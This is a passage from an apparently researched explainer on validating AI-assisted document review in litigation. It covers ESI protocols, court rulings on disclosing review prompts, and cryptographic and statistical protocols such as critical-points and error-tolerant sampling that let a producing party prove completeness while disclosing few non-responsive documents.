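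| Results the other side receives | Richness, recall, precision and elusion | Estimated recall and the figures behind it |
| If the review falls short | The parties confer and the producing party takes corrective measures | The producing party reviews more documents and repeats the validation |

The Cerebras protocol has separate rules for search terms, TAR and generative AI, whereas Beeler treated generative AI as a form of TAR. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists what a party that uses AI must disclose, including the model, its version, where it runs, which documents the party removed beforehand, which file types the AI did not process, and every prompt. If the party changes a prompt, it must send the other side a marked-up version within three business days.

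Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, adds that the party must disclose how the model's scores were distributed and how often the party revised the prompts. People must confirm every privilege decision and check for hallucination, in which a model invents information. If a party wants to apply two methods in succession, such as keywords and then AI, it must say so beforehand, compare the results with and without the extra step, and let the other side sample the documents that the combination excluded. The *Schulte* plaintiffs lacked this disclosure when they objected to the keyword step.

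Twigger, a discovery lawyer who runs Minerva26, says she would never have agreed to such terms. She guesses that the lawyers wanted to avoid a separate fight over each question, since some of Cerebras's lawyers also defend OpenAI in its copyright cases. Sidley describes one of those fights, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which also came before Illman. In 2024 the parties there disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, and whether to sample with 98% confidence and a 2-point margin of error (about 3,400 documents) or 95% confidence and a 5-point margin (about 385).

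Twigger also calls the 3% limit on elusion "pretty aggressive", but how strict it is depends on richness. At 1% richness, even a party that produced nothing would pass. If keywords had first raised richness to 10%, an elusion of 3% would mean recall of roughly 73%, close to the usual targets. The protocol's requirement to report recall therefore protects the authors better than the limit does.

The Zelis parties took most of their validation method from the Broiler Chicken protocol, including blind coding by a lawyer who knows the case, but reduced the sample from 3,000 documents to 2,000. With the same proportions as in the earlier Broiler Chicken example, the lawyer would find 360, 20 and 24 responsive documents in the three parts. Estimated recall would again be 79%, and the lawyer would have a third less work, but the interval would widen slightly, from 75% to 83% to about 74% to 84%.

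The requesting party would receive the recall calculation and the 44 responsive documents that the review had missed. It would not be told which of those documents a person had rejected and which the software had excluded from human review. It also would not see any of the 1,596 non-responsive documents in the sample or the table of individual coding decisions that the Broiler Chicken order requires. It could not tell from this exchange whether the lawyer who coded the sample had read the requests too narrowly.

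In Zelis, a party may stop its review only when the last three or four batches, totaling at least 1,000 documents, contain no more than 10% to 15% responsive documents. It must then produce the responsive documents from the last two batches so the other side can judge whether the review is still finding anything new. In the earlier gain curve example, the yield was 10% between 75% and 85% recall, so the rule could allow a party to stop not far above the 70% target.

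The recall estimate covers only documents that matched the search terms. The protocol doesn't require a sample of the rest, but the parties must confer about new terms if later evidence shows the existing ones are failing.

Generative AI may fall outside the Zelis TAR protocol, because the protocol defines TAR as machine learning trained on people's coding decisions. But the *ESI Protocol Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2026) in the same case requires the parties to confer about "TAR/AI" and then submit either an agreed protocol or their competing arguments, so a defendant that wanted to use generative AI would probably have to negotiate new terms.

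The same order requires a party to produce any responsive information it knows about, even if its search method missed it. Such a clause would have helped the plaintiff in *Lawson*, where Spirit withheld documents its reviewers had already found.

### Prompts and the model's explanations

The Cerebras parties agreed to exchange prompts, so Illman did not have to decide whether a court could compel them to. The *Schulte* plaintiffs did not ask for LinkedIn's prompts. Berman and colleagues consider the question open and advise lawyers to label their prompts as work product. They reason that a prompt resembles the written protocol lawyers give human reviewers, which a party generally does not have to disclose.

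Several 2026 rulings on other uses of AI support them. Minerva26 reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, courts protected prompts that litigants wrote while preparing their cases. But in *United States v. Heppner*, a court denied protection to someone who had used an AI tool outside the relationship with his lawyer. Twigger notes that the litigants in *Warner* and *Morgan* were working out their strategy, while a review prompt determines which documents the other side will receive. A review prompt can do both. For example, an instruction that discounts are not prices interprets the request, and the requesting party has a strong interest in contesting it, while a sentence about which executive's emails could hurt the client is a lawyer's assessment of the case.

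A court could separate the two by reading the prompt privately, as the judge in *Winfield* did with the city's account of its training. Under the Cerebras protocol, a party may withhold a prompt it considers proprietary, but must list the prompt in a log and let the opposing lawyers inspect it under the protective order.

Experts who testify have less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, an environmental suit in Connecticut over a fuel terminal, the foundation's expert was the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. She worked with a computational scientist who used GPT-4o to pick out documents for her, and she testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), the foundation objected that the prompts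 did not exist, that an agreement between the parties protected them, and that the other side had asked too late and without a formal request.

In November 2026 the district judge overruled every objection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he agreed with the magistrate judge that the prompts were discoverable as part of the expert's method, and added that they were also part of "the basis" for her opinions because they determined which documents she read. Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to disclose that basis. The foundation has until December 18 to comply, although it has no complete record of the prompts.

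That rule covers expert reports, so it doesn't require lawyers to disclose the prompts for an ordinary document review. It could matter if a party calls an expert to defend its AI review and the expert wrote or tested the prompts. The case also shows why a party should save each version of a prompt, since it may need them to show that its search was reasonable, even if the other side never sees them.

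Courts have yet to decide whether work-product protection covers the explanations that a model writes. Relativity's tool gives each document a score, a reason for its prediction and an argument against that prediction. Berman and colleagues note that a work-product claim may be weaker for these texts than for the prompt, because lawyers do not write them directly. Explanations would help in finding a narrow reading of a request, for example if an email was marked non-responsive because it discusses a discount and not a price. But explaining why a document is non-responsive requires describing what is in it, so a party that handed over the explanations for its whole null set would reveal much of what it is entitled to withhold.

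### Ireland, England and Australia

The first Irish, English and Australian rulings on TAR also relied on cooperation. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), the Irish High Court let the bank use TAR on about 680,000 documents over the defendants' objections. The judge accepted that the party making discovery normally chooses how to do it. However, he wanted the other side involved enough to ensure that the method was transparent and reliable, with checks so that each stage could be independently verified. His approach is closer to Hixson's than to Beeler's.

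In *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), an English court approved TAR for about three million documents. Later that year, in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam*, a judge in Victoria, Australia, calculated that one lawyer reading a document a minute would need 583 weeks to read 1.4 million documents. The judge appointed a special referee to help manage the discovery. The parties in both cases agreed to use TAR, so neither judge had to decide what an unwilling party must disclose.

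English judges have been more cautious than Beeler about leaving the final decision to a language model. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (2025), the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal considered it appropriate for assisting human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted that tools based on language models could handle such a complex case.

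## What is the least that must be shown to prove that nothing responsive was withheld?

Uber had to hand over a random sample of 300 documents. At the rate of disagreement assumed earlier, about 17 of them would have been in dispute, and the FTC would have learned little from the other 283. Computer scientists have asked whether a calculation could pick out the documents that matter.

With a perfect ranking, disclosing one non-responsive document would be enough to prove that nothing responsive was withheld. Suppose software ranks a million documents and the 10,000 responsive ones fill the first 10,000 places. After handing those over, the producing party only has to show its opponent document 10,001, because if that one is non-responsive, so is everything below it. In the earlier example, a random check would have required exposing about 939,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding a single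 hidden one.

Documents in real collections can rarely be put in a single perfect order. In *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022), Jinshuo Dong, Jason Hartline and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan extended the idea to documents described by many numbers. Their critical points protocol lets a party prove that its production is complete while showing as few non-responsive documents as possible. The proof depends on some strong assumptions.

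### Alice, Bob and Trent

In the paper, Alice is the producing party, Bob is the requesting party, and Trent is a third party whom both trust. Alice and Bob can each tell whether a document is responsive, and a court settles any disagreement. Trent holds all the documents and can run any calculation on them, but he cannot judge responsiveness. If he could, he would be a neutral reviewer like the one described earlier, and Bob would not need to see any non-responsive documents. The protocol suits cases where Bob will accept only his own reading of the request or a court's.

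Alice must give Trent every document before the protocol begins. Software must also have turned each document into a list of numbers, called coordinates, that place it as a point in space. If the coordinates were how often a document mentions prices and how often it mentions a certain product, each document would be a point on a sheet of paper. Finally, a straight boundary must separate the responsive documents perfectly from all the others. On a sheet of paper the boundary is a line, and with more coordinates it is a flat surface. In either case, a document is responsive if

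w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > c

where the x's are its coordinates, the w's are weights and c is a cut-off. Nobody has to know the weights or the cut-off in advance, but some choice of them must give every document its correct label.

### Which documents are critical?

A classifier is consistent with a set of labels if it reproduces all of them. Many different boundaries are usually consistent with the same labels, and they may disagree about documents that nobody has labeled yet. If P is the set of documents confirmed as responsive and N is the set confirmed as non-responsive, the paper's leak operator is

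Leak(P, N) = N, plus every document that at least one consistent classifier labels responsive

These are the documents Bob will have seen by the end of the protocol. A non-responsive document is critical if a straight boundary could still fit the labels after only that document's label was changed to responsive.

Take one responsive document at (3,3) and four non-responsive ones at (0,0), (1,1), (2,0) and (0,2).

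| Non-responsive document | Boundary that would make it responsive and leave the other labels unchanged | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | The vertical line x = 1.5 | Yes |
| (0,2) | The horizontal line y = 1.5 | Yes |
| (1,1) | None | No |
| (0,0) | None | No |

Once Bob has confirmed that (2,0) and (0,2) are non-responsive, he knows that (1,1) and (0,0) are too, without seeing them. Document (1,1) lies halfway between (2,0) and (0,2), so any straight boundary that has both of those on its non-responsive side has (1,1) there too. Document (1,1) also lies on the segment from (0,0) to (3,3), which is responsive. If (0,0) were responsive as well, (1,1) would have to be responsive, so (0,0) must be non-responsive.

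The responsive document, (3,3), reduces the disclosure. Without it, the line x + y = 1 could separate (0,0) from the other three documents, and (0,0) would also be critical.

### The protocol step by step

1. Alice gives Trent all the documents and tells him which ones she considers responsive.
2. Trent checks whether a straight boundary can separate those documents from the rest. If none can, at least one label must be wrong, and he sends Bob the whole collection.
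3. Otherwise, Trent provisionally treats the rest as non-responsive and computes which of them are critical. He sends Bob the critical documents and the ones Alice called responsive.
4. Bob labels everything he has received.
5. Trent compares Bob's labels with Alice's and refers any disagreement to the court.
6. Trent applies the leak operator to the settled labels and sends Bob any documents in the result that he has not yet seen.

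If Alice labels everything correctly, the last step adds nothing. In the example, Bob receives (3,3), (2,0) and (0,2), and the protocol ends.

The last step matters when hiding one responsive document keeps another from being critical. Suppose there are two more responsive documents, at (2,2) and (1.5,1.5), and Alice reports only (3,3). The document at (2,2) is critical, so it goes to Bob, who calls it responsive, and the court agrees. The one at (1.5,1.5) was not critical, because (2,2) lies between it and (3,3) and Alice had labeled (2,2) non-responsive. Once that label is corrected, the line x + y = 2.5 fits all the settled labels and has (1.5,1.5) on its responsive side, so Trent sends Bob that document too.

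The same process exposes a narrow reading of the request. Suppose Alice's lawyers label every discount email non-responsive, as in the earlier example. If a straight boundary separates the truly responsive documents from the rest, at least one of the mislabeled emails must be critical. Bob objects to it, and if the court agrees with him, Trent sends every other document that could now be responsive. Alice's lawyers don't choose which documents Bob checks.

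### Why the proofs work

Complete recall follows from the last step. Trent uses only labels that Alice and Bob agree on or that the court has decided. If those labels are correct, the true boundary is consistent with them. The leak operator collects every document that is responsive under at least one consistent boundary, so it collects every document that is actually responsive.

Trent could also reach complete recall by sending Bob every document. The harder part of the proof shows that when Alice is honest, the only non-responsive documents Bob sees are the critical ones. The paper proves that if any boundary with all the responsive documents on one side slides away from them without changing direction, the first non-responsive document it touches is a critical one, or ties with a critical one. A boundary that classified some other non-responsive document as responsive would therefore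 classify a critical one as responsive too, and Bob has already found the critical documents non-responsive.

No protocol that guarantees complete recall can show Bob less, because it must show him every critical document. Suppose a protocol leaves one out, and consider a second collection where that document is responsive and everything else is the same. A straight boundary can separate responsive from non-responsive documents in both collections. If Alice makes the same report in each, Bob sees the same documents and gives the same answers, and Trent cannot judge the missing document himself. The protocol therefore ends the same way, and in the second collection Bob never receives the missing document, although it is responsive. A longer exchange of questions and answers would not help, because Trent could simulate it from a single report by Alice and get the same result.

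Alice cannot reduce the disclosure by lying. If she hides responsive documents, Trent has fewer confirmed responsive documents to use in ruling out boundaries, so he may have to send Bob more. If she labels a non-responsive document responsive, Bob sees it when he checks. In every case, Bob receives all the responsive documents and at least the critical documents he would have seen if she had been honest.

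If Alice lies, Trent may have to disclose many more documents. Suppose she reports only the first 8,000 documents in the perfect ranking as responsive. Trent shows Bob document 8,001, which is responsive. Bob has not confirmed any document as non-responsive, so the true cut-off could be anywhere further down the ranking, and Trent has to send him the entire collection.

But lying does not always make Alice disclose more. When she hid (2,2) and (1.5,1.5), Bob saw the same two non-responsive documents he would have seen if she had told the truth. A dishonest party might lie and hope that Bob overlooks something, so the protocol still needs the threat of sanctions. *Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure* (Bhandari and Shan, 2025) describes a stricter version in which Bob gets the whole collection once the court finds that any of Alice's labels is wrong. This deters lying more reliably,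 but it punishes honest mistakes as harshly as lies.

### Training a classifier on a sample

In the basic protocol, Alice has to label every document. To avoid this, Trent can draw a random training sample and run the protocol on the sample alone. Bob then trains a classifier on the responsive and critical documents he has seen and sends it to Trent. Trent checks that the classifier reproduces the settled labels, runs it on the full collection and gives Bob every document it classifies as responsive.

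Bob trains on fewer examples than Alice did because he never sees the non-critical documents. His classifier will match hers only if the training method ignores those documents. The paper calls this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training classifiers, satisfies this condition. Of all the consistent boundaries, an SVM chooses the one with the widest gap between itself and the nearest documents on either side. Whatever the boundary's direction, no non-responsive document is closer to it than the closest critical one, so adding the non-critical documents back cannot narrow the gap. In the example, an SVM chooses the line x + y = 4 whether it is trained with or without (0,0) and (1,1). Document (1,1) is as close to that line as (2,0) and (0,2) are, so a document can touch the edge of the gap without being critical. The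 perceptron, an older method, adjusts its boundary after each mistake and stops when it makes no more. It does not satisfy the condition because its final boundary depends on which training examples it was given.

With an SVM, Bob gets exactly the classifier that an honest party would have trained on the fully labeled sample. Alice cannot sabotage the training by mislabeling documents, and Bob sees fewer non-responsive documents than in Kobayashi's proposal, where the requesting party codes the whole sample.

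However, the guarantee of complete recall now covers only the sample. The line x + y = 4 would miss a responsive document at (1.5,1.5) elsewhere in the collection. If the true boundary is farther out, the same line would give Bob a non-responsive document at (2.5,2.5) that no lawyer has read. Bob also has a reason not to use the SVM, because the line x + y = 2.1 would pass Trent's check by reproducing all the settled labels and would give Bob many more of Alice's documents. The parties could prevent this by agreeing in advance that Trent will train the classifier.

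### How many documents are critical?

Bhandari and Shan point out that in the worst case, Alice has to disclose every document. With two coordinates, a straight line can separate three documents in any way, as long as they don't all lie on one line. With k coordinates, a hyperplane can generally do the same for k + 1 documents. So when there are at least as many coordinates as documents, nearly every non-responsive document is critical.

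Legal collections can easily have that many coordinates. *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) used Enron emails with hundreds of thousands of coordinates each. In a training sample of 1,000 such emails, almost every non-responsive one would be critical, so Bob would see about as many non-responsive emails as if he had coded the whole sample.

If each coordinate counts one word, a single rare word is enough to make a document critical. Suppose a lunch invitation contains a restaurant's name that appears nowhere else in the collection. A boundary that gives this name enough weight makes the invitation responsive and changes no other label. Trent would then have to send the invitation to Bob, even though no lawyer would call it borderline.

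Alice would have to disclose fewer documents if each had fewer coordinates. Dong and colleagues simulated documents with 100 coordinates each, moved some of the documents so that a perfect boundary existed, and found that about 7% of the non-responsive ones were critical. In a collection of 30,000, that would be about 2,000 documents, far fewer than a random check for one hidden document would expose but far more than the 300 that courts have ordered. Alice would first have to check all 2,000 for privilege, which would cost about $10,000 at $5 each.

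The protocol could not be run on the Enron emails because they had too many coordinates. The original method tests each document against all the others, so its running time grows with the square of the number of documents. Dong and colleagues found a faster method, whose running time grows with the number of documents times the number of critical ones. With 2,000 critical documents in 30,000, the new method is about 15 times faster, but it is still slow for large collections.

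### Curved boundaries and duplicate documents

The 2022 proofs also cover some curved boundaries. The standard kernel method adds coordinates calculated from the original ones, so a straight boundary in the larger space corresponds to a curve in the original space. This makes a perfect boundary more likely to exist, but it also makes more documents critical. In the example, adding just the product of the two coordinates makes all four non-responsive documents critical. The curve xy = 0.5 puts (1,1) on the same side as the responsive document (3,3), and the curve (x − 1)(y − 1) = 0.5 does the same for (0,0).

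For other kinds of boundary, testing one label change at a time may not be enough. Bhandari and Shan consider two documents that a boundary can make responsive only together. Neither is critical, so Bob could confirm every critical document and still not know whether Alice had hidden the pair. The last step of the 2022 protocol would send him both documents even if Alice had been honest.

Two documents with the same coordinates, such as two copies of an email, cause this problem even when the boundary is straight. The 2022 paper avoids it by assuming that every document has its own point. If the example contained a second copy of the email at (2,0), neither copy would be critical, because no boundary can separate them. Bob would confirm only (0,2) as non-responsive. Boundaries that make (1,1), (0,0) or the two copies responsive would all remain possible, so Trent would have to send him everything.

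Bhandari and Shan solve this by having Trent test the documents in sequence and set aside each one that fails before testing the next. Once the first copy at (2,0) fails and is removed, the second copy passes. Bob then checks (0,2) and one copy of (2,0), and their labels again determine the rest.

### When there is no perfect boundary

If no straight boundary fits the true labels, the protocol can disclose non-responsive documents when Alice is honest and miss responsive ones when she lies. Suppose (0,0) is also responsive, so no line separates the two responsive documents from the other three. If Alice is honest, Trent concludes that her labels are wrong and sends Bob the whole collection. If she hides (0,0) and reports only (3,3), her labels fit a boundary. Bob then confirms that (2,0) and (0,2) are non-responsive but never learns about (0,0), so recall is 50% and Alice does better than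 if she had been honest.

Such collections are common. An email that just says "Yes, go ahead" may be responsive in one thread and non-responsive in another. If the coordinates reflect only the text, both emails are at the same point, and no boundary of any shape can separate them. Similarly, if Alice mistakenly labels (1,1) responsive, no line can separate it from both (2,0) and (0,2), and Bob receives everything. Dong and colleagues, who include all three designers of the protocol, call its requirements "impractical".

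The parties cannot check beforehand whether a perfect boundary exists, because that would require the correct label of every document. They therefore risk choosing too few coordinates for a perfect boundary to exist, or so many that Bob sees nearly everything.

### Who could be Trent?

Trent could be a court or an email provider, such as Google or Microsoft. An email provider already has its own copy of the messages, so Alice would find it hard to leave any out. But it wouldn't have the reports on her employees' laptops or their messages on other services. If Trent gets documents only from Alice, the protocol cannot detect any that she never gave him.

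Secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without revealing their data to each other, can often replace a trusted third party. One way to do this is to split each number into random-looking parts. If both sides agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum, Alice's computer could split the coordinate 3 into 58 and 45, which add up to 103. Bob's computer would receive the 45, which reveals nothing without the 58. The two computers can add numbers by adding their own parts, and multiply them by exchanging disguised intermediate values. At the end they would reveal only which documents are critical.

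Secure computation would protect the rest of Alice's documents from Trent as well as from Bob, but it would not stop her from leaving out a document or entering false coordinates. An email provider with its own copy offers more protection against that. Secure computation also adds a lot of work to a calculation that was already too slow for the Enron emails.

Other cryptographic tools seem to offer more. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) discusses using these proofs where people now have to disclose private information to prove a point, such as when a company shows its secrets to a negotiating partner before a deal that may fail. The speaker in a talk announced by Aarhus University went further, arguing that such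 tools "enable legal processes that do honor all rights".

That is plausible when a computer can check the fact. Alice could prove that no withheld email contains the word "price" without showing Bob the emails. But a computer cannot settle whether an email about a discount falls within a request for documents about prices. As long as only the parties and the court can judge that, and Bob insists on judging for himself, he has to see the critical documents.

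### When the verifier has its own data

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem. A prover, such as a company hired to train a classifier, has trained one, and a verifier, such as the company's client, wants to know whether it is any good. Both can draw their own random labeled examples from the same source.

If a perfect classifier exists, checking a proposed classifier takes far fewer examples than learning one. The verifier tries the proposed classifier on random examples and counts its mistakes. By the rule of three, about 300 examples without a mistake put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier is. Learning a straight boundary with 100,000 coordinates to the same accuracy might take about ten million examples. Checking is harder when no classifier is perfect. Goldwasser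 and colleagues explain that an error rate of 15% might then be excellent or very poor, depending on how well the best available classifier could do. They prove that for some families of classifiers, checking takes nearly as many examples as learning.

Bob can't use this method because he has no labeled examples of his own. Every example he draws is one of Alice's documents, so a random test exposes her non-responsive documents just as sampling the null set does. A low error rate would not satisfy him either, because when responsive documents are rare, the error rate can be low even when recall is poor.

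Later work also assumes that the verifier has data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a general method in which the verifier sends the prover a labeled sample and gets back a classifier, with a proof that no other classifier in the family fits the sample more than slightly better. This saves the verifier computing time but still requires a sample large enough to learn from.

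*Refereed Learning* (2025) has two provers and a verifier who must decide which of two classifiers is right, much as a judge hears two opposing parties. In one case, a verifier who can only draw random labeled examples cannot decide until one particular example turns up, which may take very long if that example is rare. Trent doesn't have to wait, because he holds every document and can calculate which ones Bob needs to see.

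## What if no classifier is perfect and reviewers make mistakes?

The critical points protocol in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* needs a boundary that separates all the responsive documents from all the others, and a single wrong label can expose the whole collection. Few collections can be separated this cleanly, and all review teams make mistakes. Two later papers relax these conditions. One presents a protocol that works on ordinary emails but has slightly lower recall. The other determines how much Alice must disclose when the responsive and non-responsive documents are well separated.

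### Checking a review batch by batch

Dong and colleagues start from continuous active learning (CAL), which normally shows Bob no non-responsive documents but requires him to trust the labels of Alice's reviewers. If he saw every document they read, he would not need to trust them, but Alice would expose thousands of non-responsive documents. The error-tolerant protocol shows him only some of them. For each batch:

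1. Trent runs the software and picks the top-ranked unread documents, for example 1,000 of them.
2. Alice labels the batch.
3. Trent finds the cut-off in the ranking that agrees with as many of her labels as possible.
4. He sends Bob every document Alice called responsive and every document above the cut-off.
5. He then goes down the remaining documents in order and sends Bob some of them at random, with a lower chance for each successive document.
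6. Bob labels what he receives, and the court settles any disagreement. If the sample contains a responsive document that Alice called non-responsive, Bob sees the whole batch.
7. The software trains on the settled labels and ranks the unread documents again.

In step 5, Trent sends the document in place i below the cut-off with probability c/i, or with certainty if c/i is more than 1. The constant is

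c = (2 + 2e/k) × ln(1/δ)

where e is the number of Alice's labels that disagree with the cut-off, δ is the acceptable chance that the check fails, and k is a tolerance of 1 or more. A higher tolerance lets Alice keep more non-responsive documents private but guarantees less recall.

The chance falls with i because, further down, Alice has to hide more documents to make the same difference. Just below the cut-off, hiding a few documents is enough to misplace the cut-off, so Bob checks nearly all the documents there. The cut-off would move down to place 500 only if more than half of the 500 documents above that place were responsive, and even a small sample of them would almost certainly include a responsive one.

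### What the theorem guarantees

Let e* be the number of documents on the wrong side of the best possible cut-off when every label is correct. These errors are unavoidable for a classifier that uses this ranking. In a batch with R responsive and N non-responsive documents, Dong and colleagues prove that

recall ≥ 1 − (e* + k − 1)/R, with probability at least 1 − δ

expected non-responsive disclosure ≤ (2 + 2e*/k) × ln N × ln(1/δ) + e*

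The first guarantee holds whatever Alice does, while the second assumes that she labels everything correctly. The table uses a batch with 10 unavoidable errors, 200 responsive documents, 1,000 non-responsive ones and a failure probability of 0.01. Its last two rows are not part of the theorem. One gives the direct sum of the sampling probabilities, and the other gives the number of non-responsive documents Bob would see if he checked a simple random sample large enough for the same recall guarantee.

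| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed recall | 95% | 90.5% |
| The theorem's limit on expected disclosure | 710 | 137 |
| Expected disclosure, calculated directly | about 340 | about 100 |
| Simple random sample with the same guarantee | about 340 | about 210 |

The theorem's limit is loose because it does not cap probabilities at 1. Even so, at the stricter setting, the protocol exposes about as many documents as a simple random sample, which needs neither a ranking nor a cut-off. The protocol has an advantage in larger batches. With 100,000 non-responsive documents and still only 10 errors, it would expose about 800 at k = 1, while the random sample would expose about 34,000. CAL works in small batches, where the protocol helps least.

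The guarantee also allows a dishonest party to hide some responsive documents. Suppose the 10 unavoidable errors are all responsive documents that the software ranked around place 900. If Alice calls them non-responsive, her labels fit the cut-off perfectly, so e falls from 10 to 0 and c falls from 101 to 9. Each hidden document then has about a 1% chance of reaching Bob, and Alice has about a 90% chance of hiding all ten. Recall is still the promised 95%, but the ten could be the most damaging documents in the batch. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Alice may hide such outliers with little risk.

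Some extra disclosure is unavoidable once the ranking may contain errors, because a non-responsive document no longer proves that everything below it is also non-responsive. Suppose Alice reports only the first document as responsive but hides 16 responsive documents in places 17 to 32. The best cut-off is then at place 32, because including the 15 non-responsive documents in between is a smaller error than missing 16 responsive ones. The same argument applies to place 2, places 3 to 4, 5 to 8, 9 to 16 and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. To match the best cut-off's recall in every case, Bob has to see at least one document from each block, or about 10 documents in a batch of 1,000 and 20 in a million.

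### When Alice's reviewers make honest mistakes

Despite its name, the version just described tolerates errors in the ranking better than errors by reviewers. In the Redgrave study, reviewers rejected about a third of the responsive documents they saw, which would be about 67 of the 200 in the example. If those 67 labels disagreed with the cut-off, c would rise to about 626, and Bob would see more than 90% of the non-responsive documents even if none of the mistakes turned up in his sample. If one did, he would see the remaining non-responsive documents as well.

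Dong and colleagues therefore offer a looser version, in which Alice reports only a cut-off and labels only the documents above it, and Bob checks all of those labels. Below the cut-off, Trent samples as before, but restarts at full density from any point where Bob finds a responsive document. Trent exposes the whole batch only if the responsive documents Bob has found outnumber all the others passed so far, because this proves that a lower cut-off would have been better.

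This version guarantees recall of at least 1 − 3e*/R, or 85% in the example. Expected disclosure is at most 2e* × ln n × ln(n/δ) + e*, where n is the size of the batch. In the example this limit is about 1,670, more than the 1,000 non-responsive documents in the batch, so the theorem gives Alice no assurance of privacy. Recall is lower under this version even if Alice is honest, because any responsive document below the cut-off that Bob doesn't sample counts as non-responsive.

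Whether Alice has reason to be honest depends on how much she loses by handing over a responsive document. Dong and colleagues analyze the stricter version, assuming that she loses 1 unit for each non-responsive document she exposes and v units for each responsive one she hands over. If Bob catches her, she exposes the whole batch. They prove that she does best by labeling nearly everything truthfully, provided that N is greater than both v × R and about three times the disclosure limit. At k = 1, three times the limit is about 2,130, so the result does not apply to a batch with 1,000 non-responsive documents. At k = 10, it applies to that batch only if v is below 5. Withholding an email that could decide the case is worth far more to Alice than keeping five routine messages private, so court sanctions would still have to provide most of the deterrence.

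### The experiment on the Enron emails

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on two mock requests from the 2009 TREC evaluation, which used 723,537 documents from Enron. One request concerned prepay transactions and had 2,154 responsive documents. The other concerned transactions that Enron had described as complying with certain accounting standards, and had 8,734 responsive documents. CAL ran for 30 rounds of 1,000 documents, about 4% of the collection in total. In the baseline, Bob saw everything the reviewers read.

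| Version | Recall compared with the baseline | Non-responsive disclosure compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Alice labels every document (k = 1) | The same | Up to 50% lower |
| Alice reports only a cut-off | At most 10% lower | Up to 75% lower |

The sampling rule helps explain why the first version saved no more than half. Late in a review, a batch of 1,000 might contain only 20 responsive documents scattered among the rest. The best cut-off then misclassifies all 20, which raises c to about 193, and Bob sees about half of the non-responsive documents. If there are more than about 107 errors, he sees all of the non-responsive documents.

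On the prepay request, the looser version exposed about 20% of the non-responsive documents that Alice's side reviewed. After 30 rounds, that is roughly 5,600 documents, which would cost about $28,000 to check for privilege at $5 each. A producing party would hardly call this minimal, since courts have ordered samples of 300 and the Broiler Chicken protocol exposes no non-responsive documents.

Dong and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reduce the figure much further. Their evidence is the simulation described earlier, in which even the critical points protocol exposed about 7% of the non-responsive documents. They call the comparison "more suggestive than rigorous". Reducing the figure from 20% to 7% would still be a large improvement.

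The more serious limitation is that the experiment simulated an honest Alice. In the first version she gave every document its true label, and in the second she reported the best cut-off. The results therefore show how many documents an honest party would expose, but not whether the protocol would catch a dishonest one or how it would cope with ordinary reviewers.

The theorems cover one batch at a time, and none covers the protocol combined with CAL. If Alice hides a few discount emails in the first batch without being caught, the other discount emails may never rank high enough to enter a batch, and Bob then has no chance of seeing them. In the experiment, nobody checked the roughly 693,500 documents that CAL never selected, so the parties would still need to sample those documents to estimate overall recall.

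The chance of failure also grows with the number of checks. If each of 30 independent checks had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 26%. Keeping the total near 1% would require raising c by about 74%.

### How many documents can a classifier single out?

Bhandari and Shan return to the case where some classifier is perfect, but they let that classifier come from any agreed family, however complicated its boundaries. They show that the disclosure depends on the family's Leave-One-Out dimension. This is the size of the largest set of documents in which, for every document, some classifier in the family labels only that document in the set responsive.

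For cut-offs on a single ranking, the dimension is 1. No cut-off can include the lower-ranked of two documents without including the higher-ranked one, so no pair qualifies. This agrees with the earlier result that it was enough to show document 10,001.

Suppose the family consists of date ranges, so the responsive documents are those from one unbroken period. If every document has a different date, a short enough range can single out any one of them, and the dimension equals the size of the collection.

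Bhandari and Shan prove that their protocol gives Bob every responsive document and, if Alice labels correctly, exposes no more non-responsive documents than the dimension. They also prove that this limit is nearly the best possible, because for every family there is a collection in which any protocol with full recall must expose at least the dimension minus one non-responsive documents. However, the collection in their proof contains no responsive documents, and confirmed responsive documents can greatly reduce the disclosure. In the date example, once Bob has confirmed the responsive documents from March to May, he needs to see only the last document before that period and the first one after it.

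### A sharp change at a margin of one third

For straight boundaries, the dimension depends on the margin, which measures how far the documents are from the boundary. Each document can be represented as an arrow from a common starting point on the boundary. The margin γ is the sine of the smallest angle between any arrow and the boundary, so it is 0 if a document lies on the boundary. A margin of 1/3 means that every arrow is at least 19.5 degrees from the boundary.

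If the margin is greater than 1/3, the number of non-responsive documents Alice must expose is at most

(2 + 2γ)/(3γ − 1)

This limit does not depend on the number of documents or coordinates. At a margin of exactly 1/3, the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates. Below 1/3, it grows exponentially with the number of coordinates until the size of the collection caps it.

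Bhandari and Shan's worst case shows why the change happens at 1/3. Every document has one coordinate that is the same in all of them, such as a standard email footer, and one of its own, such as the name of a restaurant that no other document mentions. The shared coordinate is √(1/3) and the unique one is √(2/3). To single out one document, a classifier gives the footer a weight of −√(1/3) and that document's restaurant a weight of √(2/3). The chosen document then scores −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 and every other document scores −1/3, so a classifier can single out any document with a margin of 1/3. If the parties can rule out boundaries with margins that small, they also rule out most of these far-fetched alternatives, and Bob no longer needs to see the documents that would refute them.

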